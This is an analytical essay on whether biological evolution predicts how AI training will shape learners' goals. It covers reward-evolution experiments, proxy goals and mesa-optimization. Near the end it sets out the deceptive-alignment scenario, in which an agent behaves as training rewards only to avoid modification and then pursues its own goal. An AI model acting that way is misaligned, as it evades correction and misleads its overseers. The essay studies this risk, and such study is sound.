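Capable learners take much more compute to run, and Byrnes bases his case on this in *Against evolution as an analogy for how humans will create AGI*. He argues that automated search works best for algorithms that take little compute to run and are too complicated for a person to write, such as image classifiers. A classifier runs in a fraction of a second, and nobody could write out by hand all the ways a truck can look. Learning algorithms are the opposite, since one run can occupy a supercomputer for weeks and the principles behind them are fairly simple.

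If an outer loop restarted a human-level learner after every edit, people would therefore end up doing the design work. Byrnes doubts that programmers would wait months between small edits. They would instead study each result, form hypotheses, run small tests and rewrite the algorithm themselves.

He also expects an evolved design to run slowly. If a search works with matrix multiplications and the learner needs to sort a list, the search may build a sorting routine out of matrix multiplications. A programmer who knew what the learner needed would use ordinary code, which could be faster by orders of magnitude.

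Results from architecture search mostly support him. The searches that trained full networks stayed within designs that people had largely fixed, and AutoML-Zero could search over learning rules only because its learners took so little compute. But the AmoebaNet and Primer searches tested small models and then enlarged the winners, so a loop does not always have to run the capable learner. This shortcut is riskier for rewards. A small agent may pursue a reward as intended only because it cannot find another way, and no test on small agents can show whether a learner that understood its fitness score would care about it.

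Byrnes's argument is weakest on the reward function, the part that matters most for a learner's goals. He expects engineers to design the learning algorithm and add their own reward function, starting with whatever is easy and adjusting it by trial and error. That is already a slow outer loop over rewards, with people choosing which version to keep. It could produce a learner with the wrong goals, even if it never produced a new learning algorithm. Unlike natural selection, though, the engineers can look at what a learner is pursuing as well as at its score.

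### A billion updates, lost at death

Pope objects to the comparison with evolution for a different reason. He argues against the "sharp left turn", a prediction that AI systems will suddenly become capable in many fields at once while the methods that kept their goals aligned stop working. Its proponents often cite human history, because humans went from stone tools to spacecraft with little change in their genes. Pope's essay, also published as *Does human evolution imply a sharp left turn from AIs?*, explains that history by what happens to an animal's learning when the animal dies.

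If a brain makes two updates a second, it makes about 1.2 billion over a 20-year generation. When the animal dies, nearly everything it learned is lost, and selection slightly shifts the mix of genes. In humans, culture saves part of what each generation learns. Pope calculates that even if only one part in 10,000 survives, culture advances about 100,000 times as fast as biological evolution. He argues that human abilities rose so quickly because culture began to preserve learning that had previously been lost at death.

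Pope argues that no sensible developer would set up the same conditions. They would have to build an inner learner whose objective left out what people want, give it billions of times as much optimization as the outer loop, and leave it unsupervised. He thinks this would be a bad idea even for someone who cared only about capability, because the same computation would add more capability in one large training run.

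Pope gives two pieces of evidence. Model-Agnostic Meta-Learning, a method for training networks that learn new tasks quickly, used 10 to 40 times as much computation on its inner loop as on its outer one. Later researchers got about the same performance after removing nearly all of the inner loop. When OpenAI developed GPT-4, it predicted some of the final model's performance from models trained with 1,000 to 10,000 times less computation. Pope doubts that all the tuning together used as much computation as the final run.

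That last guess may not hold for later models. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* cites an earlier estimate that most of OpenAI's R&D computing in 2024 went to research and experiments rather than final training runs. Still, using a few times as much computing for experiments as for the final model is far less than a factor of a billion.

The machine loops described earlier give a more direct test, and they support only half of Pope's claim. The Evolved Transformer search trained each network for about 65,000 steps on average and then threw the weights away, but these lifetimes were about 18,000 times shorter than Pope's 1.2 billion updates. In the XLand test, agents played for 20 billion steps over at most 24 generations, or more than 800 million steps per generation. Each change to the weights draws on many steps of play, so this figure is only loosely comparable with Pope's.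 Still, developers have clearly been willing to put an enormous amount of learning between two rounds of selection. In XLand they avoided throwing that learning away by passing the winning agent's weights to its copies.

### Two replies to Pope

Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes about AI, asks "Why billions?" in *Response to Quintin Pope's Evolution Provides No Evidence*. He thinks an inner learner only has to be better than the outer loop at the things that matter, by any margin. He also argues that trouble could follow even if developers supervised the inner learner, as long as the outer loop's control was too weak. Reproduction has always limited culture, for instance by keeping celibate religious communities small, but cultures still drifted away from maximizing births.

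Pope answered that his conditions describe what it would take to repeat the human jump in ability by the same mechanism, not every way an AI could end up with bad goals. This is a fair defence of his essay, but it also limits what the ratio can prove. A huge disproportion may explain why human abilities grew so suddenly, but a proxy goal can arise without one.

Another critic, writing on LessWrong, disputes the biology. Animals already pass on some of what they gain during life through teaching and imitation, conditions in the womb, inherited microbes, and structures such as beaver dams. In two regions of the monkey brain, about a tenth of the neurons respond both when the monkey acts and when it watches another do the same thing, which could help a young animal copy its parents. If these channels existed all along, the critic argues, it is surprising that a billionfold gain was still available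 to humans. Culture may instead have mattered because it was a second evolutionary process, which ran much faster than biological evolution and produced things such as language and the use of fire.

A commenter replied that without language none of these channels can carry much general knowledge, which seems right. A young chimpanzee can learn to crack nuts by watching its mother, but it cannot learn from her about anything she cannot show it. The critic's main point still holds, though. Nobody knows which change set off the growth of human culture, so the evidence doesn't justify Pope's confidence that AI development has no equivalent.

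### What weight inheritance changes

Weight inheritance removes most of the training that each generation would otherwise need. The image generators of 2017 trained for a million steps each, and a line of descent had about 40 generations. If every generation had started from scratch and trained for a million steps, the 45 workers would have needed 1.8 billion steps. With inheritance they needed 45 million. Inheritance reduces the total by a factor equal to the number of generations, so the saving grows with the length of the run.

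Byrnes expects developers of capable AI to do something similar. They would occasionally start from scratch, but mostly carry over whatever structure holds the system's knowledge from one version to the next. He points out that this works only if the new version can read the old one's knowledge, so people would have to design that structure and keep it largely fixed. Inheritance reduces the training each generation needs but restricts what the loop can change. An architecture search has the same problem when a mutation changes a layer's shape and the old weights no longer fit.

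Inheriting trained weights also makes selection less reliable at picking out good rewards. An animal born with a slightly stronger fear of snakes learns everything else with that fear in place, so its lifetime tests the fear and the learning together. When a program changes the reward of a half-trained agent, the agent keeps the habits it learned under the old reward. Its next score mostly reflects those habits, so a bad reward can spread because the agent that has it also has good weights. Mediocre network layouts could spread in the same way among the 2017 image classifiers.

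The effect on divergence is probably even larger. An animal inherits rewards but has to learn its behaviour again in the surroundings it is born into. Pope uses this to argue that modern people are new learners, trained from the start in a world with contraception and cheap sugar, rather than ancestral people moved to a new place. The old rewards therefore teach them new behaviour. Mowshowitz is not much reassured by this, because each new AI system will also train in new ways on new data.

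When agents inherit weights, selection can act directly on learned behaviour. If an agent finds a way to collect its reward that lowers its fitness score, the program can replace the agent's weights and reward with those of a better-behaved rival. Natural selection can remove an animal with a harmful habit, but a rival's learned habits pass to the next generation only through culture and imitation.

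Loops in which every learner starts from scratch are therefore the closest to animal evolution, but developers can afford to run them for many generations only with small learners. The loops that can handle large models save money by passing on trained weights. Because those weights carry learned behaviour, selection can preserve that behaviour directly, which it never could in animals.

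## Experiments in which selection shaped the learner's reward

Only a few experiments have let an outer loop change what its learners are rewarded for. The most capable learners in these experiments were a population of 30 agents that DeepMind trained to play Capture the Flag, described in *Human-level performance in first-person multiplayer games with population-based deep reinforcement learning* (Jaderberg, Czarnecki and colleagues, 2018).

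### Thirteen reward weights

The game is a version of the shooter Quake III Arena. Two teams of two try to steal each other's flag and carry it home, and the team with more captures after five minutes wins. A player can tag an opponent, who then drops any flag and restarts at base. The agents saw only the pixels on the screen. Fifteen times a second, each chose one of 540 combinations of moving, turning, jumping and tagging.

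The game engine registers 13 kinds of event, such as "I picked up the flag", "teammate captured the flag" and "I am tagged without the flag". Each agent had its own reward weight for every event, and these 13 weights were part of the inherited description. Their initial sizes were random, between 0.1 and 10. The designers chose the signs, positive for eight events and negative for five. A mutation raised or lowered a weight by 20%, which could not change its sign, so no agent could evolve a positive reward for being tagged.

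The two loops had different objectives:

- *Inner:* maximise E[Σ γᵗ w(ρₜ)], where ρₜ is the event at step t, w(ρₜ) is the agent's own weight for that event, and γ is a discount of 0.99 per step.
- *Outer:* maximise the probability that the agent's team wins.

Gradient descent optimized the first, and population-based training optimized the second. The program compared each agent with a random rival, using past results to estimate how often a team of copies of one would beat a team of copies of the other. The losing agent copied the winner's reward weights, network and hyperparameters, and each inherited number then had a 5% chance of mutating.

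A baseline agent rewarded only for the result at the end of the game learned nothing. Jaderberg and colleagues attribute this to how rare and delayed that reward is. With a discount of 0.99 per step, a reward loses half its value in 69 steps, or under five seconds. A game lasts 4,500 steps, so at the start a win is worth about 2×10^-20 of an immediate reward of the same size. That is too little to guide learning, so the agent needed rewards for events that happen every few seconds, and the outer loop had to select the events that lead to wins.

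### At most 450 rounds of selection

Each agent trained for about two billion steps, or 450,000 games, which is more than four years of continuous play. After each mutation step, an agent had to play 1,000 games before it could change again, so the outer loop could alter any one agent at most 450 times, with at least 4.5 million actions between changes. That is more rounds than in the other population-based training runs described earlier.

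A comparison with one random rival supplies at most 0.28 bits, so the whole run supplied at most about 126 bits. The loop tuned eight hyperparameters as well as the 13 reward weights. At 5 bits each, these 21 settings need 105 bits, so there was roughly enough selection to set them all if nearly every round contributed information. Many rounds probably didn't, because with a 5% mutation rate about half of all copies would have inherited the 13 reward weights unchanged.

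Early in training, the agents had a large reward weight on picking up the opponents' flag. Later this weight fell, while the reward for tagging an opponent and the penalty for an opposing capture both doubled. The agents' behaviour changed along with the weights. They learned early to wait in the enemy base for the flag to reappear. Following a teammate became common midway through training and then mostly disappeared, and defending the home base became more frequent towards the end, as the penalty for an opposing capture grew.

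Selection may have produced this result because defence wins games between skilled players. But agents also inherited trained networks, so a reward weight could have spread by luck if it belonged to an agent with a good network. The initial weights spanned a factor of 100, so copying alone could have doubled an average weight without any useful mutation.

The comparison with human-designed rewards is better evidence that the evolved rewards helped. One baseline used the same kind of network and the same population-based training, but took its rewards from the standard Quake scoring system (6 points for a capture, 1 for a pick-up, and so on). It scored 14 flags per match on Fetch, a related task in which two agents collect flags without opponents, while the version with evolved rewards scored 23. A more elaborate network, with parts running at two speeds, raised this to 37, so the network's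 design mattered at least as much as the reward.

The full agents won more often than strong human players. Teams of two agents captured an average of 16 more flags per game than teams of two humans.

This is a clear case of a proxy, the mildest grade of divergence. The agents learned to pursue pick-ups, tags and captures, and selection kept the mixtures of these that were associated with winning. But the designers had already supplied most of the goal. They chose the 13 events, the game engine recognised them, and people decided which were good or bad, leaving selection to adjust how much each event mattered.

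### Why fitness is a poor reward for a limited learner

Jaderberg and colleagues cite earlier work by Satinder Singh, Richard Lewis and Andrew Barto for the idea of a separate internal reward. *Where Do Rewards Come From?*, a 2009 paper by Singh, Lewis and Barto, treats the question as a search problem. Given a learning algorithm, a set of environments and a measure of fitness, the search tests each candidate reward function by having the learner use it for a full lifetime and recording the learner's fitness. The optimal reward function is the candidate with the highest average fitness.

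The candidate rewards normally include fitness itself. For a learner with unlimited time and memory, no other reward would work better. A limited learner often reaches higher fitness with a different reward, and weak selection isn't the reason, because the search can try every candidate.

One example is a small grid with food in one corner and water in another. The animal is hungry except just after eating, and it can eat only when it isn't thirsty. After a drink, it has a 10% chance at each step of becoming thirsty again. Fitness is the number of steps on which the animal is not hungry, and thirst is not part of the measure.

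Suppose the water is five moves from the food, and the animal learns by a standard method that updates the value of one action at a time. If its only reward is for not being hungry, it first learns from a successful meal that eating at the food is good. It must then learn that the last move towards the food is good, then the move before that, and so on back to the water, before it can learn that drinking is worthwhile. It has to learn these seven things in order, while thirst keeps returning and spoiling attempts. If thirst itself is unpleasant, the first drink is rewarded immediately.

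The best rewards in the search penalised thirst as well as hunger, but the size of the thirst penalty matters. An animal that cared only about thirst could stand beside the water and drink whenever it needed to. It would be free of thirst about 90% of the time, but its fitness would be zero because it would never eat.

Competent selection should be expected to produce a proxy whenever the learner is short-sighted or short-lived. In the grid world, a proxy beats the true target even under a perfect search. A proxy also did better in Capture the Flag, where the agents learned nothing from the true target. These results weaken the common view that evolution "failed" to give people the goal of reproducing because its selection was too crude.

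Scott Niekum, Andrew Barto and Lee Spector (2010) replaced the exhaustive search for reward functions with genetic programming, which breeds small programs. They also found rewards that let an agent learn faster than the task's own reward did. They thought such searches would be most useful where lifetimes are short or where environments vary or change.

### Creatures with inherited evaluations

The experiments described so far relied on a computed score. In 1991, David Ackley and Michael Littman built a simulated world without one, in which creatures wandered a grid of plants, predators, trees and walls, and reproduced if they gathered enough energy.

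Each creature has two small neural networks. The *action network* picks its moves and learns during life. The *evaluation network* takes in the same sensory information and rates how good the situation is with a single number. Its weights come from the parent, with mutations, and never change during life. After each move, the creature compares the new rating with the previous one. Learning makes that move more likely in similar situations if the rating rose, and less likely if it fell.

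A creature that inherits a positive weight for nearby plants therefore learns to walk towards them, much as if it had inherited an appetite for plants. A creature that inherits a positive weight for nearby predators learns to walk towards predators, so it probably leaves few descendants.

The original paper left out the learning rates and many other settings. Roupassov-Ruiz and Zuo (2026) rebuilt the world and published all its settings in *Survival Dynamics of Neural and Programmatic Policies in Evolutionary Reinforcement Learning*. Their grid is 100 by 100, and each creature has 28 inputs, so 28 inherited numbers determine how a neural evaluation network scores a creature's situation. They also tested creatures that used short lists of soft if-then rules instead of the two networks. They ran 4,000 trials for each type of creature and recorded how long the population lasted, up to a limit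 of 2,000 steps.

| What the creatures had | Neural networks: mean steps survived | Rule lists: mean steps survived |
|---|---|---|
| Learning and evolution | 1,075 | 1,277 |
| Learning only | 1,015 | 1,149 |
| Evolution only | 837 | 1,013 |
| Neither | 905 | Not tested |

Learning and evolution together did best for both designs, as in the original study. But adding evolution to learning increased survival time by only 6% for neural creatures and 11% for those with rule lists. Neural creatures that evolved without learning did slightly worse than creatures that moved entirely at random, which lasted 864 steps.

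The short limit probably explains much of this. One plant provides enough energy for 333 moves, so a whole trial covers only about six full stomachs, and selection had little time to improve the evaluations. It is more surprising that learning helped when nothing was inherited, because those creatures learned from evaluations that selection had never tested. Part of the benefit of learning must therefore have come from something other than well-chosen goals. We can't tell from survival times what the evaluations came to favour. We can conclude only that these creatures pursued a proxy, since the design gave them nothing else to pursue.

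### What happens to an evaluation over a long run

Ackley and Littman followed one of their populations for millions of steps. At first, the genes for evaluating plants stayed nearly constant, a sign that selection was preserving them, while the genes for the starting action network varied. Later the pattern reversed. Approaching plants had become an instinct, so the genes for evaluating them could vary more freely.

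This is an instance of the Baldwin effect, in which evolution gradually makes innate what individuals used to learn. Nolfi and Floreano explain it in *Learning and Evolution* with a model by Geoffrey Hinton and Steven Nowlan. A creature has 20 possible connections and gains an advantage only if all 20 are right. Without learning, selection has to find the one correct combination out of about a million, and a creature with 19 correct connections does no better than one with none. With learning, some genes can leave their connection open, and the creature settles it by trial and error during its life. A creature with 15 correct genes and 5 open ones has only 32 combinations to try, so it will probably succeed. Such creatures succeed sooner when they have fewer open genes, so selection slowly replaces the open genes with fixed ones.

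The replacement is beneficial because learning has drawbacks. Nolfi and Floreano list several, including poor performance while the animal is still learning and the risk that it learns the wrong thing.

This suggests that evolved goals can diverge even when the environment stays the same. Once a behaviour is innate, the reward that used to teach it is less necessary, so selection on it weakens and the reward can drift. The drift is limited, because a creature that found plants unpleasant would learn to avoid them and lose its instinct. But a weak or slightly wrong reward might persist for a long time, and it could matter again if conditions changed and the creature had to relearn.

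In *Evolution of Rewards for Food and Motor Action by Simulating Birth and Death*, Yuji Kanagawa and Kenji Doya (2024) gave each agent a reward function inherited from its parent with mutations. Agents learned throughout their lives, and those that kept their energy up lived longer and had more children. From random beginnings, the populations evolved a positive reward for food, as one would expect. In some runs the reward for moving became slightly negative, which saves energy, and in others it became strongly positive, which made the agents restless and inefficient at finding food.

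The restless agents had a drive to move that seems to have wasted energy in the world they evolved in, yet selection did not remove it. Perhaps the drive led young agents to food before they had learned to look for it, which would have made it a useful proxy. Kanagawa and Doya also found that rewards for less important foods were unstable when the world contained poor and poisonous ones, while the reward for normal food remained stable. Selection stabilized the rewards that mattered most for survival while the others drifted, much as the drift limit would predict.

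### Rewards for other agents' success

Selection can also act on how much an agent's reward depends on how others do. Wang, Hughes and colleagues tested this in *Evolving intrinsic motivations for altruistic behavior* (2018), with a population of 50 agents that played in groups of five. In one game, players collect apples, which grow only if somebody leaves the orchard to clean a river, so each player does best by letting the others clean.

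Each agent's reward was the apples it collected plus the output of a small evolved network whose input was how well the other players were doing. The agents failed to cooperate when they met at random and selection depended only on individual success. They did cooperate when selection scored the reward networks by the whole group's success, while each agent's ordinary learning was still scored by its own apples.

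The agents thus evolved a motive that sometimes reduced their own harvest. Whether this counts as divergence depends on whose fitness is meant. The reward networks were selected on the group's score, and the motive was a good proxy for that score. It was a poor proxy for the individual's score, so an observer who knew only the individual scores would have judged the agents badly misaligned with their own fitness.

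### When learning works against selection

In Griffioen, Smit and Eiben (2008), agents evolved in a shared world and also learned by reinforcement, with energy as the reward. Learning could change how attractive they found certain actions, including mating. The agents learned to favour what brought them energy and lost interest in mating, so learning undid the behaviour on which evolution depended, a failure that resembles contraception. Adding a separate reward for mating solved the problem.

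The researchers appear to have set these rewards by hand, so the goal did not evolve. The result still shows that a sensible-looking proxy can lower fitness without any change in the surroundings, because it omits reproduction. Selection should correct this kind of error fastest. If the reward had been heritable, any agent born with even a slight reward for mating would have left far more offspring than its rivals.

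Selection can sometimes make good use of an inner objective it cannot change. Nolfi and Floreano describe a 1994 experiment in which simulated animals were selected for eating food but learned during life to predict what they would sense after their next move. In each generation of 100, the 20 that had eaten most produced five offspring each. Each offspring inherited the weights its parent was born with, before any learning, plus five small mutations. This selection supplied 2.3 bits per generation, or about 230 bits over the 100 generations they plot, more than the Capture the Flag population can have received.

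Selection had found starting weights from which learning to predict also improved the animals' foraging, although no reward or error signal referred to food. Their behaviour served fitness even though the inner objective was an entirely different quantity. A gap between the two objectives therefore doesn't by itself determine how an agent will behave, because an outer loop can compensate through whatever else it controls, at least while the environment stays the same.

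### Tests in a changed environment

Among the larger experiments, the Fetch task comes closest to a test for mismatch, the second grade of divergence. The rewards had evolved in a game with opponents, and Fetch has none, so the weights for tagging and for conceding flags no longer had any effect. The full agents still collected 37 flags per match, compared with 44 for agents of the same design trained only on Fetch. With the simpler network, the evolved agents collected 23 and the Fetch-trained agents 30.

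The agents therefore kept about four fifths of the performance that specialised training would have given them. But they weren't retrained on Fetch, so the test measured how well their existing behaviour transferred, not what a new agent would have learned from the old rewards. Fetch was also an easy change, since picking up and capturing flags was still the right strategy.

In a harder test, two professional games testers played as a team against a fixed pair of agents. On a single complicated map that the agents had never seen in training, the testers studied the routes the agents used most, drew diagrams, and after six hours could beat them consistently. When the map changed every game, as it had in training, the testers won only 25% of games. The test also exposed rigid habits in the agents, because they could not learn from their defeats.

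*Continuously evolving rewards in an open-ended environment* (2024) describes a simplified ecosystem in which agents kept learning while the researchers changed conditions so that survival required different behaviour. The population gave up an activity that had been rewarded at first but had become harmful, and responded appropriately to new kinds of object. The method revises the reward function as agents learn and their expectations fail. Animals can do a little of this, as when a food that once made them ill becomes disgusting. But people designed this algorithm to revise rewards, so the results are poor evidence of what selection would do without it.

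Nolfi and Floreano report that Ackley and Littman later found that letting offspring inherit what their parents had learned was far more effective than ordinary evolution in a constant environment. Takahiro Sasaki and Mario Tokoro found that in a changing environment, offspring that had to learn everything again did much better. The Capture the Flag agents inherited their parents' trained networks, so these results suggest that they were well suited to stable rules and would have been at a disadvantage if the rules had kept changing.

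A proper test of mismatch would evolve a reward, freeze it, change the world, and train new learners from scratch under the old reward. None of the experiments above did all of this, but the test would be easy to run with the hungry and thirsty animal. The search could settle on a reward that penalises thirst, and the rules could then change so that the animal can eat while thirsty. The best strategy would now be to stay at the food and eat. A newborn with the old reward would still learn to walk to the water every time it got thirsty, and would go hungry on the way. This outcome follows almost directly from the rules, which suggests that mismatch in a simple learner requires only a reward that the outer loop can no longer update, not a large amount of selection.

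None of these learners was in a position to know about selection and be indifferent to it. Jaderberg and colleagues tested whether their agents' internal states encoded the answers to 40 questions about the game, such as whether the agent was holding the flag, at five points in time from the recent past to the near future. The agents encoded many of the answers well, and may even have kept track of who was winning. But agents were compared and chosen for copying outside the game, where they couldn't observe the process, and nothing in training gave them a reason to work out that it existed.

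## Whether a larger loop is what evolution's divergence requires

Machine loops are far smaller than biological evolution and have produced little divergence. Divergence depends on the size of the loop, but also on what offspring can inherit, how freely the learner can diverge and whether the world changes. More candidates or generations would help with only some of these factors.

### What each grade of divergence needs

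A proxy needs a reward that offspring inherit and that mutation can change. It also needs a learner that finds its own ways to get the reward, and enough selection to favour some rewards over others.

The learner's freedom matters because a fixed reflex cannot produce new behaviour. The commenter who answered Sotala most fully contrasts blinking with drives such as curiosity, altruism and the fear of death. For most of history nobody could eradicate a disease. Then people learned to make vaccines in bulk, set up international bodies and wiped out smallpox. This new behaviour required no new drive, although an observer might have thought that humans had suddenly evolved one to eradicate diseases.

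A mismatch needs all of this, followed by a change in the world that selection does not correct for in time. Suppose that after such a change, one learner in 30 has a better reward and so leaves 5% more copies per generation than the others. Chance aside, the better reward takes ln 29 / ln 1.05, or about 69 generations, to reach half the population. For people, that is nearly 1,900 years. In the Capture the Flag run, which allowed at most 450 rounds of selection, 69 rounds would be about 15% of the training. A mismatch can therefore last much longer in a slow loop than in a fast one. If developers stop selecting and release the learner, the loop never corrects the mismatch.

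Informed indifference needs a learner that can understand the score, in a population where caring about the score has not spread. Pope points out that no ancestral human had the concept of inclusive fitness, so nobody could value it and selection had no such trait to favour. Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues (2019) add in *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* that an inborn wish to spread one's genes would have required an inborn model of DNA and of what affects fitness, because early humans could not learn about these from their senses. Food and pain are much easier for a genome to specify. A larger ancestral population would hardly have made humans more likely to evolve to value fitness.

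The table checks the main loops against these conditions, with the human line for comparison.

| Loop | Reward that selection can change | Learning during a lifetime | Enough selection to set the reward | Learner able to understand the score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Population-based training, 2017 | One weight, on Atari only | Yes | Yes, for one weight | No |
| Capture the Flag | 13 weights | Yes | Roughly | No |
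| Ackley and Littman's world, rebuilt in 2026 | 28 numbers | Yes | Doubtful in so short a run | No |
| AutoML-Zero | Yes, through the learning rule | Yes, on tiny tasks | Yes | No |
| Architecture evolution | None | Yes | Does not apply | No |
| Population-based training of language models, 2026 | None | Yes | Does not apply | Possibly |
| Model merging | None | None that changes the weights | Does not apply | Possibly |
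| Evolution strategies on language models | None | None that changes the weights | Does not apply | Possibly |
| Darwin Gödel Machine | None, only tools and instructions | Only within a task | Does not apply | Probably |
| Human line | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |

No machine loop in the table combines an inherited reward with a learner that could understand its score, and a larger population would not change that. The loops that work on language models do not vary the reward, and the loops that evolve rewards use small agents.

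### The argument that the loops are too weak

People who think the loops are too weak can argue that selection builds no goals that could diverge from fitness, because the loops pass on few bits, vary few settings, and use rewards written by people.

The shortage of bits is real. Apart from AutoML-Zero, the loops that train their learners pass on tens of bits, or a few hundred at most. Whether that is enough depends on how much selection has to build, and Hubinger and colleagues offer a toy model of this. Suppose that a learner will meet N kinds of situation, each of which calls for different behaviour, and that the outer loop has P bits to spend. It can spend them on ready-made habits, but it then has to divide them among all N situations. Or it can spend f(x) bits on building a learner that adds x bits of its own search in whatever situation it meets. Each situation then gets a total of

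(P − f(x))/N + x

bits. The best value of x is the point at which one more bit of inner search would cost N bits to build. P has no effect on this value, except that f(x) cannot exceed P.

The paper does not specify f. If f(x) were x², then with 100 kinds of situation the best learner would supply 50 bits of search and take 2,500 bits to build. A loop with 130 bits, like the AmoebaNet search, could build a learner that supplies only about 11 bits of search. A loop with 100 million bits would still build the 50-bit learner and use its remaining bits for habits. In this model, a larger loop increases how much the learner searches only until the loop has enough bits to build the best learner. Most machine loops don't need to build a learner because engineers supply it.

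The small number of settings is a design choice and has little to do with scale. *AutoML-Zero* notes that earlier searches often varied a single ingredient, such as the architecture, the changes made to training images or a curiosity reward, and left everything else to human designers. Byrnes says in *Against evolution as an analogy for how humans will create AGI* that such a search is not the "lead designer" of the learner.

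People also write most of the rewards, sometimes even in research that sets out to imitate evolution. Abrantes, Abrantes and Oliehoek (2020), in *Mimicking Evolution with Reinforcement Learning*, gave simulated creatures a reward for the survival and reproduction of their genes, so no outer loop had to discover one. They note that this works only in a simulation, where the reward can come from outside the creature. *Inclusive Fitness as a Key Step Towards More Advanced Social Behaviors* (2025) similarly proposes one reward for how long an agent's genetic information lasts, another for the amount of shared genetic material in the world, and a third that combines the two. These rewards match fitness by design, so they are not evolved goals.

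The argument therefore holds for architecture evolution and model merging, but only because neither has an inherited reward. It fails for Capture the Flag, where selection supplied roughly enough bits to set the reward weights.

### Proxies without a large loop

Small loops can produce proxies because a proxy saves the learner work. Hubinger and colleagues describe a proxy as a calculation done in advance. In their example, a child who dislikes pain already has a reason not to stub its toe, while a child who cares only about spreading its genes would have to work out that the injury slightly lowers its chance of reproducing twenty years later.

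This advantage exists at any population size. Singh, Lewis and colleagues, in *Intrinsically Motivated Reinforcement Learning*, found that the reward that best serves fitness can include intrinsic motivation, the drive to do something for its own sake. *Learning to Win, Lose and Cooperate through Reward Signal Evolution* (2021) extended this work to Pong, where the agent also faces an opponent.

Byrnes imagines a case without an evolving population, in which a demigod called Ev designed humans on the African savannah 100,000 years ago and wanted them to have high inclusive fitness. She gave them a powerful learning algorithm and sensible drives, such as an aversion to injury and a taste for sugar. She tested and adjusted the design, then left people to themselves. Today she would find them eating ice cream, exploring video games instead of their surroundings, and taking drugs to suppress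 the hunger she gave them. Ev did what an engineer does when writing a reward function. People's learning and the changed world caused the divergence from her goal, so it did not require selection, let alone a large amount of it.

Scale may still affect which goals appear. The Capture the Flag agents could evolve only new mixtures of rewards that the designers had listed, whereas evolution had to build sense organs that detect sugar before it could make sugar rewarding. Building detectors takes far more bits, but it also allows a loop to produce drives that nobody thought of. People who warn about divergence mostly worry about such unexpected goals, and the small loops provide little evidence about them.

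### Whether stronger selection closes the gap

Divergence might rise and then fall as a loop gets stronger. Without selection, no goals evolve. Weak selection produces crude proxies for fitness, and stronger selection in a stable world should replace them with rewards that track fitness more closely.

Hubinger and colleagues argue that a search that improves step by step will tend to find a learner that pursues proxies before one that pursues fitness. Both learners have to understand how their actions affect the proxies, but one that pursues fitness through those proxies also has to understand how they affect fitness. That extra understanding is useless until the learner knows how to affect the proxies. They think the learner's goal might move closer to fitness later, but they are less sure of this.

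*Brittle Unpredictable Proxies*, part of the website for Yudkowsky and Soares's 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, argues that the early proxies may last. Squirrels had to survive the winter long before any squirrel could plan for it, so they evolved an urge to bury nuts. Yudkowsky and Soares think that an AI trained by gradient descent would probably pass through a similar stage and keep some of its shallow drives as it became more intelligent. That is plausible, but they have no measurement of how much of those drives further training would remove.

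Long selection for a chosen target seems to have worked in dogs. The essay *selective breeding as an alternate analogy for gradient* points out that people have selected dogs for their behaviour towards humans, and that dogs have lower resting levels of stress hormones than wolves and strong hormonal responses to human faces. Many breeds hardly ever attack people unprompted. The essay also warns that a superintelligent dog might prefer to replace humans with better owners. Breeders have tested dogs only in situations that dogs can get into, where liking people and liking to be well looked after lead to much the same behaviour.

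More selection cannot separate two goals that always earn the same score. Hubinger and colleagues give the example of an agent trained to reach doors in mazes where every door is red. An agent whose goal is to reach doors and one whose goal is to reach red things will score equally well, even after another million rounds in the same mazes. Their scores could differ only in a maze with a blue door or a red object that is not a door.

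A developer can vary the training situations to separate such goals. Hubinger and colleagues argue that this gets exponentially harder as the intended goal becomes more complex. If describing the goal takes 20 bits, there are about a million shorter descriptions, and if it takes 30 bits, about a billion. Separating them may be easier than these numbers suggest, because one situation can rule out many rival goals at once. If each new situation ruled out half of the remaining rivals, 20 situations would narrow a million goals down to about one. But some goals differ only in situations that cannot arise during training, such as one where the learner knows that training has ended.

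A limited learner may also do best with a proxy no matter how strong selection is, as in the example of the thirsty animal. In that case, the gap narrows only if the learner becomes more capable.

Other learners can also keep the gap from closing. Abrantes and colleagues explain in the 2020 paper that if a single agent learns in an otherwise fixed world, selection can approach a best reward. If many agents evolve together, each agent's behaviour changes what is good for the others, so the best reward keeps changing and selection has no fixed reward to approach. A larger population with more competition could make this worse.

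Hubinger and colleagues also describe *deceptive alignment*, in which strong selection can improve a learner's score without improving its goal. In their example, an agent wants to reach corner B of a small grid, but the training score rewards reaching corner A. Training can change the agent only after each of the first two of five episodes. If the agent goes to B in the first episode, training changes its goal and it reaches B only once. If it goes to A twice and then to B, it reaches B three times. An agent that cares about all five episodes and understands this arrangement will therefore go to A during training.

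The agent must have a goal that extends past the next update, know what the training selects for, and expect the threat of modification to end. Its score then no longer depends on what it wants, so selection loses most of its influence over the goal. Selection could look completely successful while the agent was indifferent to its score. This informed indifference is more worrying than the human kind, because people have never had to hide theirs from natural selection.

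Humans are hard to place on such a curve. *Evolution Solved Alignment (what sharp left turn?)* counts them as a success for evolution because, by its measure, they have done more than 10,000 times as well as a typical great ape species. But a large population shows only that human drives have been compatible with growth so far, not that people want to maximise their fitness or that the same drives will keep the population growing.

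*The Evolution Argument Sucks*, a post from 2026, argues that most people do want a future with others like themselves in it, which is close to wanting to pass on their traits. It also points out that nobody knows how much selection acted on human goals, and that genomes that specify goals even as well as ours does may be extremely rare. If so, evolution was a strong loop, and its task was much harder than adjusting the weights of a network. A commenter replied that people measurably have far fewer children than they could, and that an AI with the same relation to its training signal would count as misaligned.

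Nobody appears to have measured this curve directly by repeating a proper test of mismatch under weak, moderate and strong selection. The existing evidence suggests that stronger selection improves behaviour in the situations that selection covers, but gives much less reason to expect improvement in other situations.

### Gradient descent as the counterpart of evolution

Hubinger and colleagues compare evolution with gradient descent, which would make population size irrelevant. In their terms, gradient descent is normally the *base optimizer*, and a network that searches for good actions by its own standard is a *mesa-optimizer*. Evolution was the base optimizer that produced human brains. Training a single large model would then be the closest equivalent to human evolution, even with a population of one.

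They write the relation between the two levels as

θ* = argmax E[O_base(π_θ)], where π_θ = argmax E[O_mesa(π | θ)].

Here θ stands for the network's weights, and π_θ is the behaviour that best serves the network's own objective, O_mesa. Training picks the weights whose behaviour scores best on the training objective, O_base. O_mesa affects the result only through the behaviour it leads to, so training can settle on any objective that produces good enough behaviour. The formula also applies to natural selection.

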